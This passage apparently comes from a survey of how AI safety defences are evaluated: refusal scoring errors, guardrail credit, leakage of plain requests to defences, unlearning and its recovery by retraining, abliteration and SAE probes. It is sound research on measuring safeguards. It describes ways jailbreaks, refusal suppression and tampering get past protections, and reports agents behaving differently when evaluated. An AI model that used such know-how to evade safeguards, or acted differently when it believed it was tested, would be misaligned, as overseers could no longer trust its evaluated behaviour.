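Nutfullin and colleagues checked how often this happened in 28,000 stored outputs from harmless questions. The rule had flagged 7,532 of them, or 27%. They had a language model label nearly all of the flagged outputs and about a tenth of the rest. From its labels, they estimated that only about 138 were refusals, or 0.52% of usable outputs. The rule also missed genuine refusals, since 27 of 31 outputs that they identified as direct system refusals contained none of the keywords.

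The judge classed 7,376 of the flagged outputs as answers, and 6,648 of these false flags came from the three configurations, out of seven, that included the reasoning prompt. The rule wrongly flagged about 55% of outputs in those three configurations and fewer than 5% in the other four.

A scoring error does less harm when it is the same in both conditions. Let r be the true refusal rate, d the share of refusals that the rule detects and e the share of ordinary answers that it wrongly flags. The measured refusal rate is

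m = rd + (1 − r)e.

Let r be the true refusal rate, d the share of refusals that the rule flags, and e the share of answers it wrongly flags, with subscripts 1 and 0 for the defended and undefended systems. If the defence changes neither d nor e, the measured difference is (r₁ − r₀)(d − e). This understates the true difference but has the right sign, as long as the rule flags refusals more often than answers. If the defence raises only e, the measured difference is (1 − r)(e₁ − e₀), although the model refuses no more than before. For example, if e rises from 5% to 55% and the true refusal rate is 0.5%, the defence seems to add about 50 percentage points of over-refusal. Testing more prompts would narrow the error bars but would not remove this bias.

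On harmful requests, the same error makes a defence look better, because the rule counts any answer containing a listed word as safe. Adding the reasoning prompt and another safety prompt together raised the rule's safety score in 27 of 32 combinations of model and test set. For InternVL3.5-8B on one set, the score rose from 88% to 100%. Some of these gains may be real, but Nutfullin and colleagues can't tell how much is due to the wording because they no longer have the individual answers. The rule also scored empty answers as safe, and three of the eight models had returned nothing to harmless questions in the prompt format used for the harmful ones.

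The replacement judge was unreliable in a different way. On 580 outputs that it labelled twice, its two verdicts matched 95.3% of the time. But positive agreement, the share of all refusal labels that belong to matching pairs, was only 18.2%. Those two percentages imply that the judge labelled 3 outputs as refusals both times, 27 only once and 550 neither time. The high overall agreement came almost entirely from outputs that were obviously answers.

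The estimates for particular models and defences are too unstable to compare. The highest refusal rate, 3.24%, drops to 0.4% if conflicting labels are resolved differently. The gap between 7,532 and 138 is much more reliable, because the judge would have had to miss thousands of refusals to close it.

Nutfullin and colleagues also found that three of their seven planned benchmarks had not tested what they were supposed to. In one, images existed for only 360 of 2,000 entries, and the software could silently send the text alone. Readers could not have detected this from a table of success rates.

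The audit covers one group's archive, so it can't show how many other papers contain the same error. But any paper that scores a safety prompt by keywords could contain it, and HarmBench, a 2024 jailbreak benchmark, had already rejected keyword matching as unreliable.

### Disagreement between automated judges

Trained classifiers can make errors as large as those from keyword matching. In *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), a scorer that detects toxic language flagged 3 of 1,040 responses to GCG attacks, but none of the 48 labelled as successful attacks. Most of those 48 gave harmful instructions in inoffensive language. The scorer still matched the labels on 95% of responses because nearly all the attacks had failed, so checking only overall agreement would have made it seem to work well.

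Classifiers designed for safety do better, but they disagree with each other. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) compares three of them on answers from models that look up documents before responding. Averaged over all models and conditions, LlamaGuard flagged 14% of answers, ShieldGemma 17% and WildGuard 20%. Despite these similar averages, the classifiers often disagreed about individual answers, with pairwise kappas from 0.47 to 0.66, and each was more sensitive to certain kinds of harm. The overall trends were mostly the same whichever classifier scored the answers. This supports using the scores to compare conditions over a large sample, but not treating 14% or 20% as the true rate of harm.

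In Alotaibi and Ahmed's test of seven safeguards, the grader returned refusals instead of scores for 240 of 8,003 responses (3%). Though few, the refusals were concentrated where attacks succeeded most often. Counting them as failed attacks would have lowered the reported attack success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points per defence. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead resolved these cases before reporting the rates.

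*Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a test of seven judges on Chinese-language answers, proposes a minimum set of facts to publish about any judge, including the share of unsafe answers it catches, the share of safe answers to risky questions that it wrongly flags, and how the researchers treated disputed outputs. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) partly meets this standard by checking its automated evaluator against human labels. It also cautions that attack success rates still depend on how testers configure the attack.

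### Company reports before and after mitigation

In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, the research organisation FAR.AI argues that companies should publish test results from both before and after they apply safety interventions, which companies often call "mitigations". Tests of the model without safeguards show what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model, and tests of the finished system show whether the safeguards work.

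FAR.AI compared published reports on seven systems, the newest from early 2025. Only OpenAI's o1 had detailed results from tests both before and after safety mitigation. OpenAI had not yet published a detailed report for its Deep Research system. Anthropic had tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, but had not reported tests after mitigation. Google's report on Gemini 1.5 included tests after mitigation but not before, and Alibaba gave only basic results for the finished Qwen-2.5. For Llama 3.1, Meta wrote only one sentence, which said it had detected no meaningful increase in what malicious users could do. FAR.AI found no reported safety evaluation for DeepSeek's R1.

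Seven prominent systems are not a representative sample, and all of them are now old. FAR.AI does not appear to have updated the comparison, but it has published a "Minimal Standard for Safeguards" in a 2026 report on its AI security leaderboard, which *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) cites.

A small experiment in the same article illustrates why FAR.AI wants both kinds of result. On questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, o1 and GPT-4o both scored 70% to 75%, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 45%. FAR.AI then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon. GPT-4o complied with 50% of them, while o1 and Gemini each complied with fewer than 15%. Because Gemini scored lower on the chemistry questions, an attacker who got past its safeguards would gain less.

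FAR.AI had no access to the models without their safeguards, so it ran both tests on the finished products, choosing chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger a refusal. Because the two tests used different requests, subtracting o1's compliance rate from its chemistry score would not give the effect of its safeguards. A company that also used different requests for its two tests could publish results from before and after mitigation, as FAR.AI recommends, and still leave out the undefended baseline.

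### From a test score to a deployed system

Even a correctly measured improvement in a safeguard's score does not show that the deployed product is safer. New training adds no protection if the company's existing filter already blocks every attack that the training stops. Xin and colleagues' criticism of tests that leave out the filters therefore applies to evaluations of defences as well as attacks.

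A model's behaviour can also differ between a test and ordinary use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in comparable production situations. All six models did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for had a large effect. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the success rate in opposite directions.

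If the gap were the same with and without a safeguard, the evaluation would make both systems look too unsafe but would still measure the safeguard's benefit correctly. The effect of stating the test's purpose is more troubling, because a safety prompt may reveal that purpose. For example, an instruction to watch for prompt injections hints at what the test is about, so it might help more in an evaluation than in real work. Developers could check for this by giving the undefended agent a neutral description of the test's purpose and seeing how much the safety prompt still improves on that baseline. A separate filter that leaves the model's input unchanged avoids this problem.

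So the objection is strongest against claims about the size of a benefit. If one filter beats another on varied attacks, with the rest of the product in place, it will probably be the better choice in deployment, even though the test can't show how many harmful answers the filter will prevent there.

### Recovering an omitted cost

An audit can correct a published figure only if the researchers kept the data needed to recalculate it. Nutfullin and colleagues could re-estimate refusals because they had stored the answers to harmless questions. For harmful requests they had only totals, so they could identify the scoring error but not correct it. If a paper never tested harmless requests, an audit has no answers to rescore. *Who Judges the Judges?*, for instance, has no set of harmless questions and acknowledges that it can't estimate over-refusal in real use.

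Results on harmful requests do not show how a model treats benign ones. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested four models on requests disguised by an encoding. Their scores were within 0.08 of one another on harmful requests but spread over two-thirds of the possible range on benign requests. According to the paper, evaluations of encoded attacks do not normally include benign requests, or the same requests in plain text as a baseline. An auditor could see that such an evaluation lacked benign requests, but would have to run the models to learn whether they refused very few of them or almost all.

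## Separating a guardrail's effect from the model's own refusals

Guardrail blocks and the model's own refusals can look alike, and many evaluations don't separate them. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) argue in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published results for guarded systems normally combine the effects of the guardrail and the model's own safety training, though they don't count how many papers do this.

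### Counting refusals by source

Evaluators who run the system themselves can often separate guardrail blocks from the model's own refusals using outputs they have already stored. This works when the guardrail replaces blocked content with a preset message, as AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes for Amazon's guardrails. An evaluator can count every output that exactly matches the message as a block, then have a person or a language model look for refusals among the rest. The match has to be exact because a search for similar wording would count some of the model's refusals as blocks.

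An evaluation that counts only the guardrail's refusals can miss the model's own. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, put a simple text-matching filter in front of Gemini 2.5 Flash and tested the system on 60 attack prompts and 300 paraphrases. It blocked 6 of the originals and 5 of the paraphrases, the same counts as when a dummy program with no language model replaced Gemini. Maiorano concludes that Gemini's safety training added nothing measurable on these prompts. But the test counted only the filter's fixed message and certain error codes, so it would have missed refusals that Gemini phrased differently.

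Error codes can also come from components that don't check for safety. In an earlier run, two of Maiorano's dummy systems seemed to block 98% to 100% of prompts because the test exceeded their limit of five requests per second. When the test ran more slowly, one blocked none of the original prompts and the other blocked 10%.

A model that a company hosts may also have a filter that the evaluator didn't install. Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic's service returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of one type of disguised request, whether or not they had added a defence, so their "undefended" Claude baseline already included a filter. They used models running on their own computers for the tests where this mattered most.

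### Added and redundant blocks

To find out what would have happened without the guardrail, an evaluator needs a matched run, in which the same requests go to the undefended baseline. Counting blocks isn't enough, because the model might have refused the same requests itself.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, stored an unguarded answer for every prompt in their test. They used Jev, a model that returns a probability for a question such as whether a prompt is harmful, to filter requests to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. Their totals for 720 harmful prompts give this four-way table:

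| | Model would have answered | Model would have refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked | 510 | 188 | 698 |
| Filter passed | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Total | 527 | 193 | 720 |

When refusals are counted by source, the filter accounts for 698 of the system's 703, or 99%. But only 510 of those were added blocks, where the model would have answered without the filter. The other 188 were redundant because the model would have refused anyway. The filter therefore caused a drop of 71 percentage points in the share of harmful prompts answered (510/720). Treating every block as a prevented answer would give 97 points.

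Let a be the number of added blocks, b the redundant blocks, c the prompts that pass and get an answer, and d those that pass and get a refusal. With n prompts in total,

credited share = (a + b)/(a + b + d), and causal effect = a/n.

The unguarded model answers a + c prompts and the guarded system answers c, so subtracting the second total from the first gives a. Subtracting a from the number of blocks then gives b, the number of redundant blocks. Readers can therefore calculate b if a paper reports the number of blocks and the number of answers with and without the guardrail. This works for a filter that passes requests on unchanged. It can fail for a defence that rewrites requests, because rewriting can also cause the model to answer something it would have refused.

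The filter's share of the credit depends on which component acts first. If the model had responded first, and the filter had then applied the same decisions only to prompts the model didn't refuse, the model would get credit for 193 refusals and the filter for 510, or 73%. The same 17 answers would have reached users.

The share of redundant blocks also depends on the prompts. On AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests, 33% of the filter's blocks were redundant. On the unsafe prompts from XSTest, which the model refused less often, 10% were.

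The filter blocked 24 of 250 benign prompts, and the model would have answered all 24, so every block added to over-refusal. Other guardrails may show a similar imbalance, because a well-trained model already refuses most harmful requests and answers most benign ones. A filter therefore has few harmful answers to prevent but many benign requests it could block by mistake.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari counted an output as an answer if it wasn't empty and contained none of 14 refusal phrases, so not every answer was harmful. When one of them read 40 of the 527 answers the model gave without the guardrail, 34 were harmful. If the same proportion holds for the blocked prompts, about 430 of the 510 blocks the guardrail added prevented a harmful answer.

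A matched run needs only one extra response per prompt, but that response may change if the evaluator sends the same prompt again. Zhang and colleagues compared ten pairs of identical runs on hosted models, with 100 prompts in each run and random sampling turned off. The attack success rate changed by at most 7 percentage points between runs, but the verdict changed on as many as 28 of the 100 prompts. Totals from a single matched run are therefore more reliable than its labels for particular prompts.

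### The "0%, 45%, or 99%" study

Zhang and colleagues examined how much a guardrail's credited share could change while the guardrail stayed the same. Their main comparison placed WildGuard, a text-only guardrail, in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. They disguised harmful requests from HarmBench using two methods and tested 100 prompts for each combination of model, method and setting.

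| What WildGuard read | Blocks per 100 prompts | Refusals by the model | WildGuard's share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harmless placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | 91 (InternVL3), 36 (Pixtral) | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The first two settings can occur in deployment, but the third can't, because an attacker who disguises a request doesn't also send the plain version.

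The first row also differs from the others because its image requests were not disguised. A cleaner comparison in the same work presents the same 100 plain harmful requests as text and as images. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text and none as images, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 as text and none as images. Neither guardrail receives images, so they also blocked none of 200 benign requests in images. GuardReasoner-VL, which does receive images, blocked nearly every harmful request in both formats.

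Matched runs show how much harm those blocks prevented:

| Guardrail and format of the request | Blocks per 100 prompts | Attack success on InternVL3, without → with | Attack success on Pixtral, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, text | 100 | 5% → 0% | 45% → 0% |
| Llama Guard 3, text | 81 | 5% → 5% | 45% → 9% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, text | 99 | 5% → 0% | 45% → 1% |
| WildGuard, image | 0 | 8% → 7% | 60% → 59% |
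| Llama Guard 3, image | 0 | 8% → 9% | 60% → 61% |
| GuardReasoner-VL, image | 98–99 | 8% → 0% | 60% → 2% |

Llama Guard's 81 blocks did not change attack success on InternVL3 but lowered it by 36 percentage points on Pixtral. A company choosing a guardrail therefore needs to test it with the model it plans to use. Even an accurate block rate measured with another model may be a poor predictor of how much the guardrail will reduce attack success.

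On the disguised requests, WildGuard blocked 28 to 30 prompts per 100, but attack success fell by 9 to 20 points. Three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Roughly 10 to 19 blocks per 100 prompts prevented no harm, because the model would have refused or given an answer that didn't help the attacker.

### Letting a defence read the plain request

The 99% setting comes from the evaluator's choice of which text to give the defence's internal checks. When testing disguised requests, the evaluator has both the plain request from the benchmark and the disguised version sent to the system. Giving the checks the plain request provides information that no deployed defence would have. A deployed defence would receive only the disguised version, and recovering the plain request from it would already mean defeating the disguise.

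WildGuard seemed to lower attack success by 38 to 59 percentage points when it read the plain text, compared with 9 to 20 points when it read what the attacker sent.

The largest correction involved a different defence, ECSO, which lets the model answer and then asks it whether the answer is harmful. If so, the model describes the attached image and answers again using the description, without seeing the image. Each step after the first includes a copy of the user's request. ECSO does nothing when there is no image, so Zhang and colleagues compared disguised text alone with the same text plus an irrelevant image.

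On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, adding the picture lowered attack success from 68% to 5% when ECSO's later steps used the plain request. When those steps used the disguised request, the benefit fell from 63 percentage points to 3, which was not statistically significant. But the two versions ran on different days, and hosted models can change. When the researchers repeated both in one round of testing, the benefit with the disguised request was 11 points, also not significant. That is a better estimate than 3, but most of the original benefit is still not explained by anything ECSO could do in deployment.

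That case was the most extreme of seven. In the first round, three of the seven corrected benefits were significant, ranging from 15 to 27 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the corrected benefit was slightly larger than the original, at 27 points compared with 24.

Zhang and colleagues predicted that the plain text would matter most when ECSO judged whether the first answer was harmful. To check, they gave the plain text to one step at a time on InternVL3 and Pixtral. The plain text made no significant difference at the judging step. At the final answering step, it lowered attack success by 18 and 26 points in the two cases where the overall effect was largest. The test had replaced the disguised request with the plain one just before the model wrote its final answer, which made the request much easier to refuse.

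The error doesn't affect every defence. SemanticSmooth rewrites a request several ways, has the model answer each version, and selects a response by majority vote. Giving it the plain request affected only the vote, which takes place after the model has answered, and made no significant difference to attack success. Without the plain request, SemanticSmooth lowered attack success on InternVL3 from 57% to 2% against one type of disguise.

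### Replication, released code and limits

Zhang and colleagues repeated their comparison of three defences on the two open models. They calculated 12 gaps between attack success with the disguised request and with the plain one, and the median gap changed by 3 points between rounds. The main exception was one ECSO gap, which fell from 23 points to 10. WildGuard again blocked 98% of prompts when given the plain request and 28% to 30% when given the disguised one. Its reduction in attack success was less stable, at 14 to 28 points in the second round. The same team used the same models and scoring, so the repeat is good evidence against a chance result but would not reveal a flaw in the scoring.

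Evaluators can easily make this error by following released code. ECSO's reference implementation fills every step from a single prompt field, which can't hold both the attacker's text and the benchmark's plain request. If an evaluator connects that field to the plain request, ECSO receives that request instead of the attacker's text, and the software gives no warning.

Zhang and colleagues also inspected one benchmark and the code of four other projects. The benchmark stores both texts without marking which one the attacker sends. One project stores the plain text but never uses it, another checks only the model's output, and a third keeps the two texts separate and documents the difference. Apart from their own measurements, they found no published result that this error had inflated. In their abstract, they call the problem "an artifact carried by the literature", a stronger claim than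 this evidence supports. The inspection shows that other evaluators could easily make the mistake, but it doesn't provide an estimate of how many have.

The effect may also differ in size for other models and attacks. The comparison of defences covered two open models and two types of disguise, and no attacker adapted to the defences. The researchers used a language model to judge harm. Three other judges agreed on the direction and significance of the main contrasts they rescored, but for some results their attack success rates differed by a factor of two to four. The harm and refusal judges also flagged the same 5.2% of responses, some of which began with a refusal and then partly answered. These judging problems affect the estimates of harm much more than the block counts, which rely on exact matches.

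### Redundant blocks as insurance

A company might reasonably keep a guardrail whose blocks are mostly redundant, because the model could fail later. A new version might have weaker safety training, or an attacker might discover a jailbreak. The results for plain text requests offer some support for this. The same 100 WildGuard blocks prevented only 5 harmful answers on InternVL3 but 45 on Pixtral. A company that switched from InternVL3 to Pixtral would benefit much more from the guardrail than its earlier tests suggested.

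One way to test this insurance is to disable the model's refusals and see what the guardrail still blocks. A forum post, *refusal direction abliteration in falcon3 1b instruct*, describes a small experiment of this kind. With the internal activity associated with refusal suppressed, the model complied with 94 in 100 harmful prompts, up from 2. A classifier running on a separate, unaltered copy of the model blocked 99 in 100. If both tests used the same prompts, the classifier would prevent at most 2 harmful answers from the intact model and at least 93 from the altered one.

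That result supports using a guardrail against damage to the model's safety training, but it is much weaker evidence about jailbreaks. Disabling refusals leaves the prompts unchanged, whereas a jailbreak changes the text that both the model and the guardrail read. The same jailbreak may therefore get past both, which would make their failures correlated.

For jailbreaks, a better test is to collect attacks that succeed against the unguarded model and measure the share that the guardrail stops. The closest equivalent in the four-way table is a/(a + c). Jev blocked 510 of the 527 harmful prompts that the model answered, or 97%, but those prompts were undisguised. Judging by the net reductions on Zhang and colleagues' disguised requests, WildGuard stopped 16% to 39% of otherwise successful attacks in the first round and 24% to 53% in the second.

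Xin and colleagues ran a similar test on Mistral-7B, measuring how often filters detected attacks that had already succeeded against the model. Across their wider experiments, they conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every type of jailbreak they tried. Counting a detection by any one filter is too generous, because the PromptGuard filter also flagged every benign prompt in their test. LlamaGuard wrongly flagged 6% of benign prompts and OpenAI's o3, used as a filter, flagged 14%, so their detections are more useful evidence. Xin and colleagues also report that two Llama models resisted most jailbreaks, and that the attacks that did succeed against them tended to be harder for filters to detect. A guardrail's catch rate on attacks that beat a weak model may therefore overstate the protection it would give a stronger one.

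Most of those attacks were not designed to evade filters. The insurance argument would be more convincing if a guardrail still stopped a large share of attacks after attackers adapted to both the guardrail and the model. The same evaluation would need to count the additional benign requests the guardrail blocks, because these blocks affect users even while the model's own refusals are working.

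## Comparisons with cheap alternatives

A safeguard can beat the undefended baseline and still be a poor choice, because a much cheaper method might have worked as well. The invented company's filter, for example, prevented no more harm than one sentence added to the model's instructions. Researchers have compared cheap alternatives with methods that train a model to forget dangerous knowledge, methods that edit its internal activations, and monitors that use a separate language model to screen requests. The cheap alternative often did well, but several results depended on how much data or tuning each method received.

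### What counts as equal effort

Suppose an old defence and every version of a new one each stop half of all attacks. Researchers test ten versions of the new defence and one of the old, each on 100 attacks, and report the best result for each defence. Each measured attack success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The lowest of ten independent rates is, on average, 1.54 standard errors below the true rate, so the new defence will seem about 8 points better. With 100 versions, it will seem about 12.5 points better. The false gain is smaller if all versions face the same attacks, because their errors are then correlated.

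Researchers can remove this error by using one set of attacks to choose the version and another to report its result, but the comparison can still be unfair. If the ten versions really differ in quality, the best one is better than a typical version, but the best of ten versions of the old defence might have been just as good. In that case, the gain comes from the search, and the researchers wrongly credit it to the new method.

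Unequal data has a similar effect. A classifier trained on thousands of labelled requests has an advantage over a language model that receives only a written instruction. Unequal computing power also matters, since a larger classifier usually catches more. Such comparisons can still be useful to a developer who has the labelled data and can run the larger classifier. But when the method, data and computing power all differ, the comparison can't show which of them produced the gain.

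### Unlearning against prompts and filters

Unlearning is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a model while leaving the rest intact. In *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) tested whether a prompt or a filter could achieve the same effect on three existing benchmarks. The one closest to AI safety was WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology, cybersecurity and chemistry used as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone make weapons or launch cyberattacks.

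The prompt instructed the model to answer incorrectly if a query could be used to create a weapon. The filter used Llama-2-7B, a small open model, to judge whether a question concerned topics such as biology and computer science, and if so, whether it would suit a general college exam. If a question was on topic but unsuitable, the system instructed the main model to give a random incorrect answer. SSD and RMU are unlearning methods that change the model itself.

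| Method | Biology (lower is better) | Cybersecurity (lower is better) | Chemistry (lower is better) | General knowledge, MMLU | Conversation score, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.7% | 44.0% | 45.8% | 58.1% | 7.33 |
| SSD | 50.2% | 35.0% | 33.8% | 40.7% | 5.48 |
| RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 45.8% | 57.1% | 7.10 |
| One-line prompt | 48.7% | 39.8% | 39.0% | 46.1% | 6.81 |
| Filter | 47.5% | 37.4% | 35.3% | 56.6% | 6.48 |

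The filter came within 3 points of SSD on every dangerous subject and did far less damage to general knowledge. It was much less effective than RMU on biology, where RMU removed 84% of the model's margin over the 25% expected from guessing among four options, and the filter removed 42%. However, RMU did nothing on chemistry, and the prompt lowered general knowledge by 12 points.

These scores also overstate how well the prompt and the filter work, because a model that follows an instruction to answer incorrectly still has the knowledge. A user who knew about the instruction could rule out whatever option the model chose.

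Neither side received much tuning in this comparison. Thaker and colleagues chose generic prompts after some trial and error and didn't adapt them to each model. They copied the scores for SSD and RMU from the paper that introduced WMDP, so small gaps between those scores and their own could come from differences in set-up.

The other two benchmarks gave mixed results. Thaker and colleagues tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter books by adding a prompt that told it to answer as if it had never known about them. The prompt halved the model's measured familiarity with the series but did worse than 20 steps of unlearning. It also cut the model's score on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, from 58% to 19%, whereas 120 steps of unlearning cut it only to 56%.

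On TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors, a one-line prompt had no effect. A filter that searched for the authors' names withheld 92% to 100% of the answers it was supposed to withhold and none of the others. It worked so well because nearly every question named the one author it concerned, so the result reflects the benchmark's design more than the general strength of keyword filters. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, warns that properties many of them share can produce misleading advances.

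Later work shows how much the result depends on who builds the baseline. A project reprinted in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compared its own method with the same kinds of prompt and filter, and both baselines reduced the conversation score from 7.99 to about 1.9. In the original tests, neither scored below 6.48. A drop that large probably reflects the set-up more than any general weakness of filtering, and it made the new method, which scored 7.57, look far better.

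Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, built a stronger filter. They group examples of the material to be forgotten and have a language model write a refusal rule for each group. The system then measures how close each new question is to each group. If the question is close to any of them, a language model reads the relevant rules and decides whether to refuse. With Qwen3-14B, this filter refused 96% of the WMDP biology questions and 3% of the general-knowledge questions. A filter adapted from Thaker and colleagues refused 47% and 28%, respectively.

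The older filter received only a description of the subject and no examples, so the newer filter's improvement may come partly from the examples and not from the rules. Either way, showing that a new unlearning method beats the 2024 filter is no longer enough.

### When the weights are public

Thaker and colleagues assumed that users could reach the model only through a company's interface and wouldn't try to jailbreak it. If the company releases the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), a prompt or filter gives no protection, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without it. Unlearning changes the weights themselves, so its protection could in principle remain after release, which is the main reason to prefer it.

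Most unlearning methods have failed under attack. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) attacked a range of them and defeated every one, most effectively by training the model further. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reports that Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with the unlearning method RMU by training it on as few as 10 unrelated examples. They concluded that unlearning was about as robust as ordinary safety training, because both mostly hide knowledge without removing it.

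Researchers can also make unlearning look robust by tuning the attack badly. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) retrained several unlearned models on biology text. Some needed more training steps to recover, but only at small learning rates, where each step changes the weights very little. When the researchers tried a wide enough range of learning rates, no method prevented recovery. An attack needs as much tuning as a defence, and here the extra tuning takes an attacker only a few more runs.

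Some newer methods have the same weakness. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a 91% cut in attack success on Qwen3.5-4B, but accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The paper concludes that the method mainly teaches the model to refuse. The method in *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) doesn't resist full retraining either, but a model's developer can apply the same weight change again afterwards. This helps a company that lets customers retrain a model on its own servers, but not when someone downloads a copy, because they have no reason to reapply the change.

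In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) obtained much better results by removing documents about hazardous biology before training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on data filtered with a list of keywords and, in some versions, a classifier. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of hazardous biology text, whereas earlier defences generally failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues compared their models with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. They chose it because previous tests had found it the most resistant to tampering, which makes the comparison more convincing than one with an average method.

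The screening used less than 1% of the computing needed for training, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. But a developer with a finished model would have to train it again from the start, so the added computing is small only if the screening is planned before training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, for example by a search tool. No defence in the study withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied information.

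### Steering and sparse autoencoders

Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its activations while it generates text. Researchers can find what to alter with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to express the activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at once. They label each feature with the concept it seems to represent, then strengthen a feature to bring its concept into the model's answers. An alternative that takes less effort is to ask the model to mention the concept.

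Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared these approaches on 500 concepts, using two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. A language model rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (c), followed the user's instruction (i) and read fluently (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f),

which is zero if any rating is zero. A method therefore can't score well by inserting the concept into nonsense. A separate test measured how well each method detected concepts in existing text, using AUROC, where guessing gives 0.5.

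| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a steering method trained on labelled examples | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE, features chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
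| Word counts | not applicable | 0.914 |

The prompt did better than steering even though steering was tuned more. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, chose the best and tested it on five others. The prompt had no strength to adjust, and a language model wrote it from the concept's name.

Unequal data explains much of the SAE's poor result in detection. The supervised methods had 144 labelled examples per concept, while the SAE had only automatically generated labels for its features. When Wu and colleagues used the same examples to choose SAE features, the detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering didn't improve. Counting words detected concepts almost as well as the improved SAE, without looking inside the model. Wu and colleagues attribute the success of word counts to statistical biases in text written by language models,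 so concepts would probably be harder to detect in human writing.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) answered with what they call a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They selected and labelled SAE features using posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts by topic. On several sites, the selected features steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, but overall they were still less effective than prompting.

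Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from the earlier study, so the match with LoRA is weaker evidence than it seems. They used simpler topic labels, such as "baseball", and the prompt's score rose on them too. LoRA's might also have risen if they had rerun it. Their ratings of the concept alone are more persuasive, because SAEs and prompts were tested on the same labels and the gap between them mostly closed. Wu and colleagues describe choosing the steering strength separately for each concept in *AxBench*, contrary to Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that it used one strength for all features, which would have been a serious handicap.

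Jørgensen and Hansen further object that a prompt can seem an unfair baseline, since developers trained the model to follow instructions. The objection matters for finding out whether SAE features represent real concepts, but much less for a developer choosing a safeguard, who can use the instruction training at no extra cost. Neither study tested safety behaviour such as refusing harmful requests, so a prompt's advantage could be smaller when an attacker tries to override it.

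In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared SAEs with linear probes for detecting harmful intent in prompts. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They reported that SAEs did worse than the probes on prompts unlike those used in training. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic SAE research a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's later decision to judge such research by its results on concrete tasks.

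Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used a better test of whether SAEs add anything. A method that loses on average can still be worth having if it wins on some data sets, as SAEs sometimes did. The researchers therefore compared a combination of SAEs and simpler classifiers with a combination of the simpler classifiers alone. Adding SAEs gave no consistent improvement. The researchers also used simpler methods to reproduce apparent successes of SAEs, such as finding mislabelled or poor-quality data. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, two of them describe these findings as "substantially more negative" than their own earlier ones.

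The best remaining case for SAEs is that they can discover concepts nobody thought to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues argue in *Position* that SAEs are most useful for this task, whereas the negative results concern known concepts. A linear probe can't discover new concepts, because it needs labelled examples of a concept first. But discovery is harder to score because, as *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, researchers can't easily tell whether an SAE has found meaningful features without a list of the true ones.

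### Probes against language-model monitors

Companies can screen requests by having a second language model read each one, but this can be expensive. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen requests for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to running costs. A probe costs far less because it reads activations that the main model has already computed.

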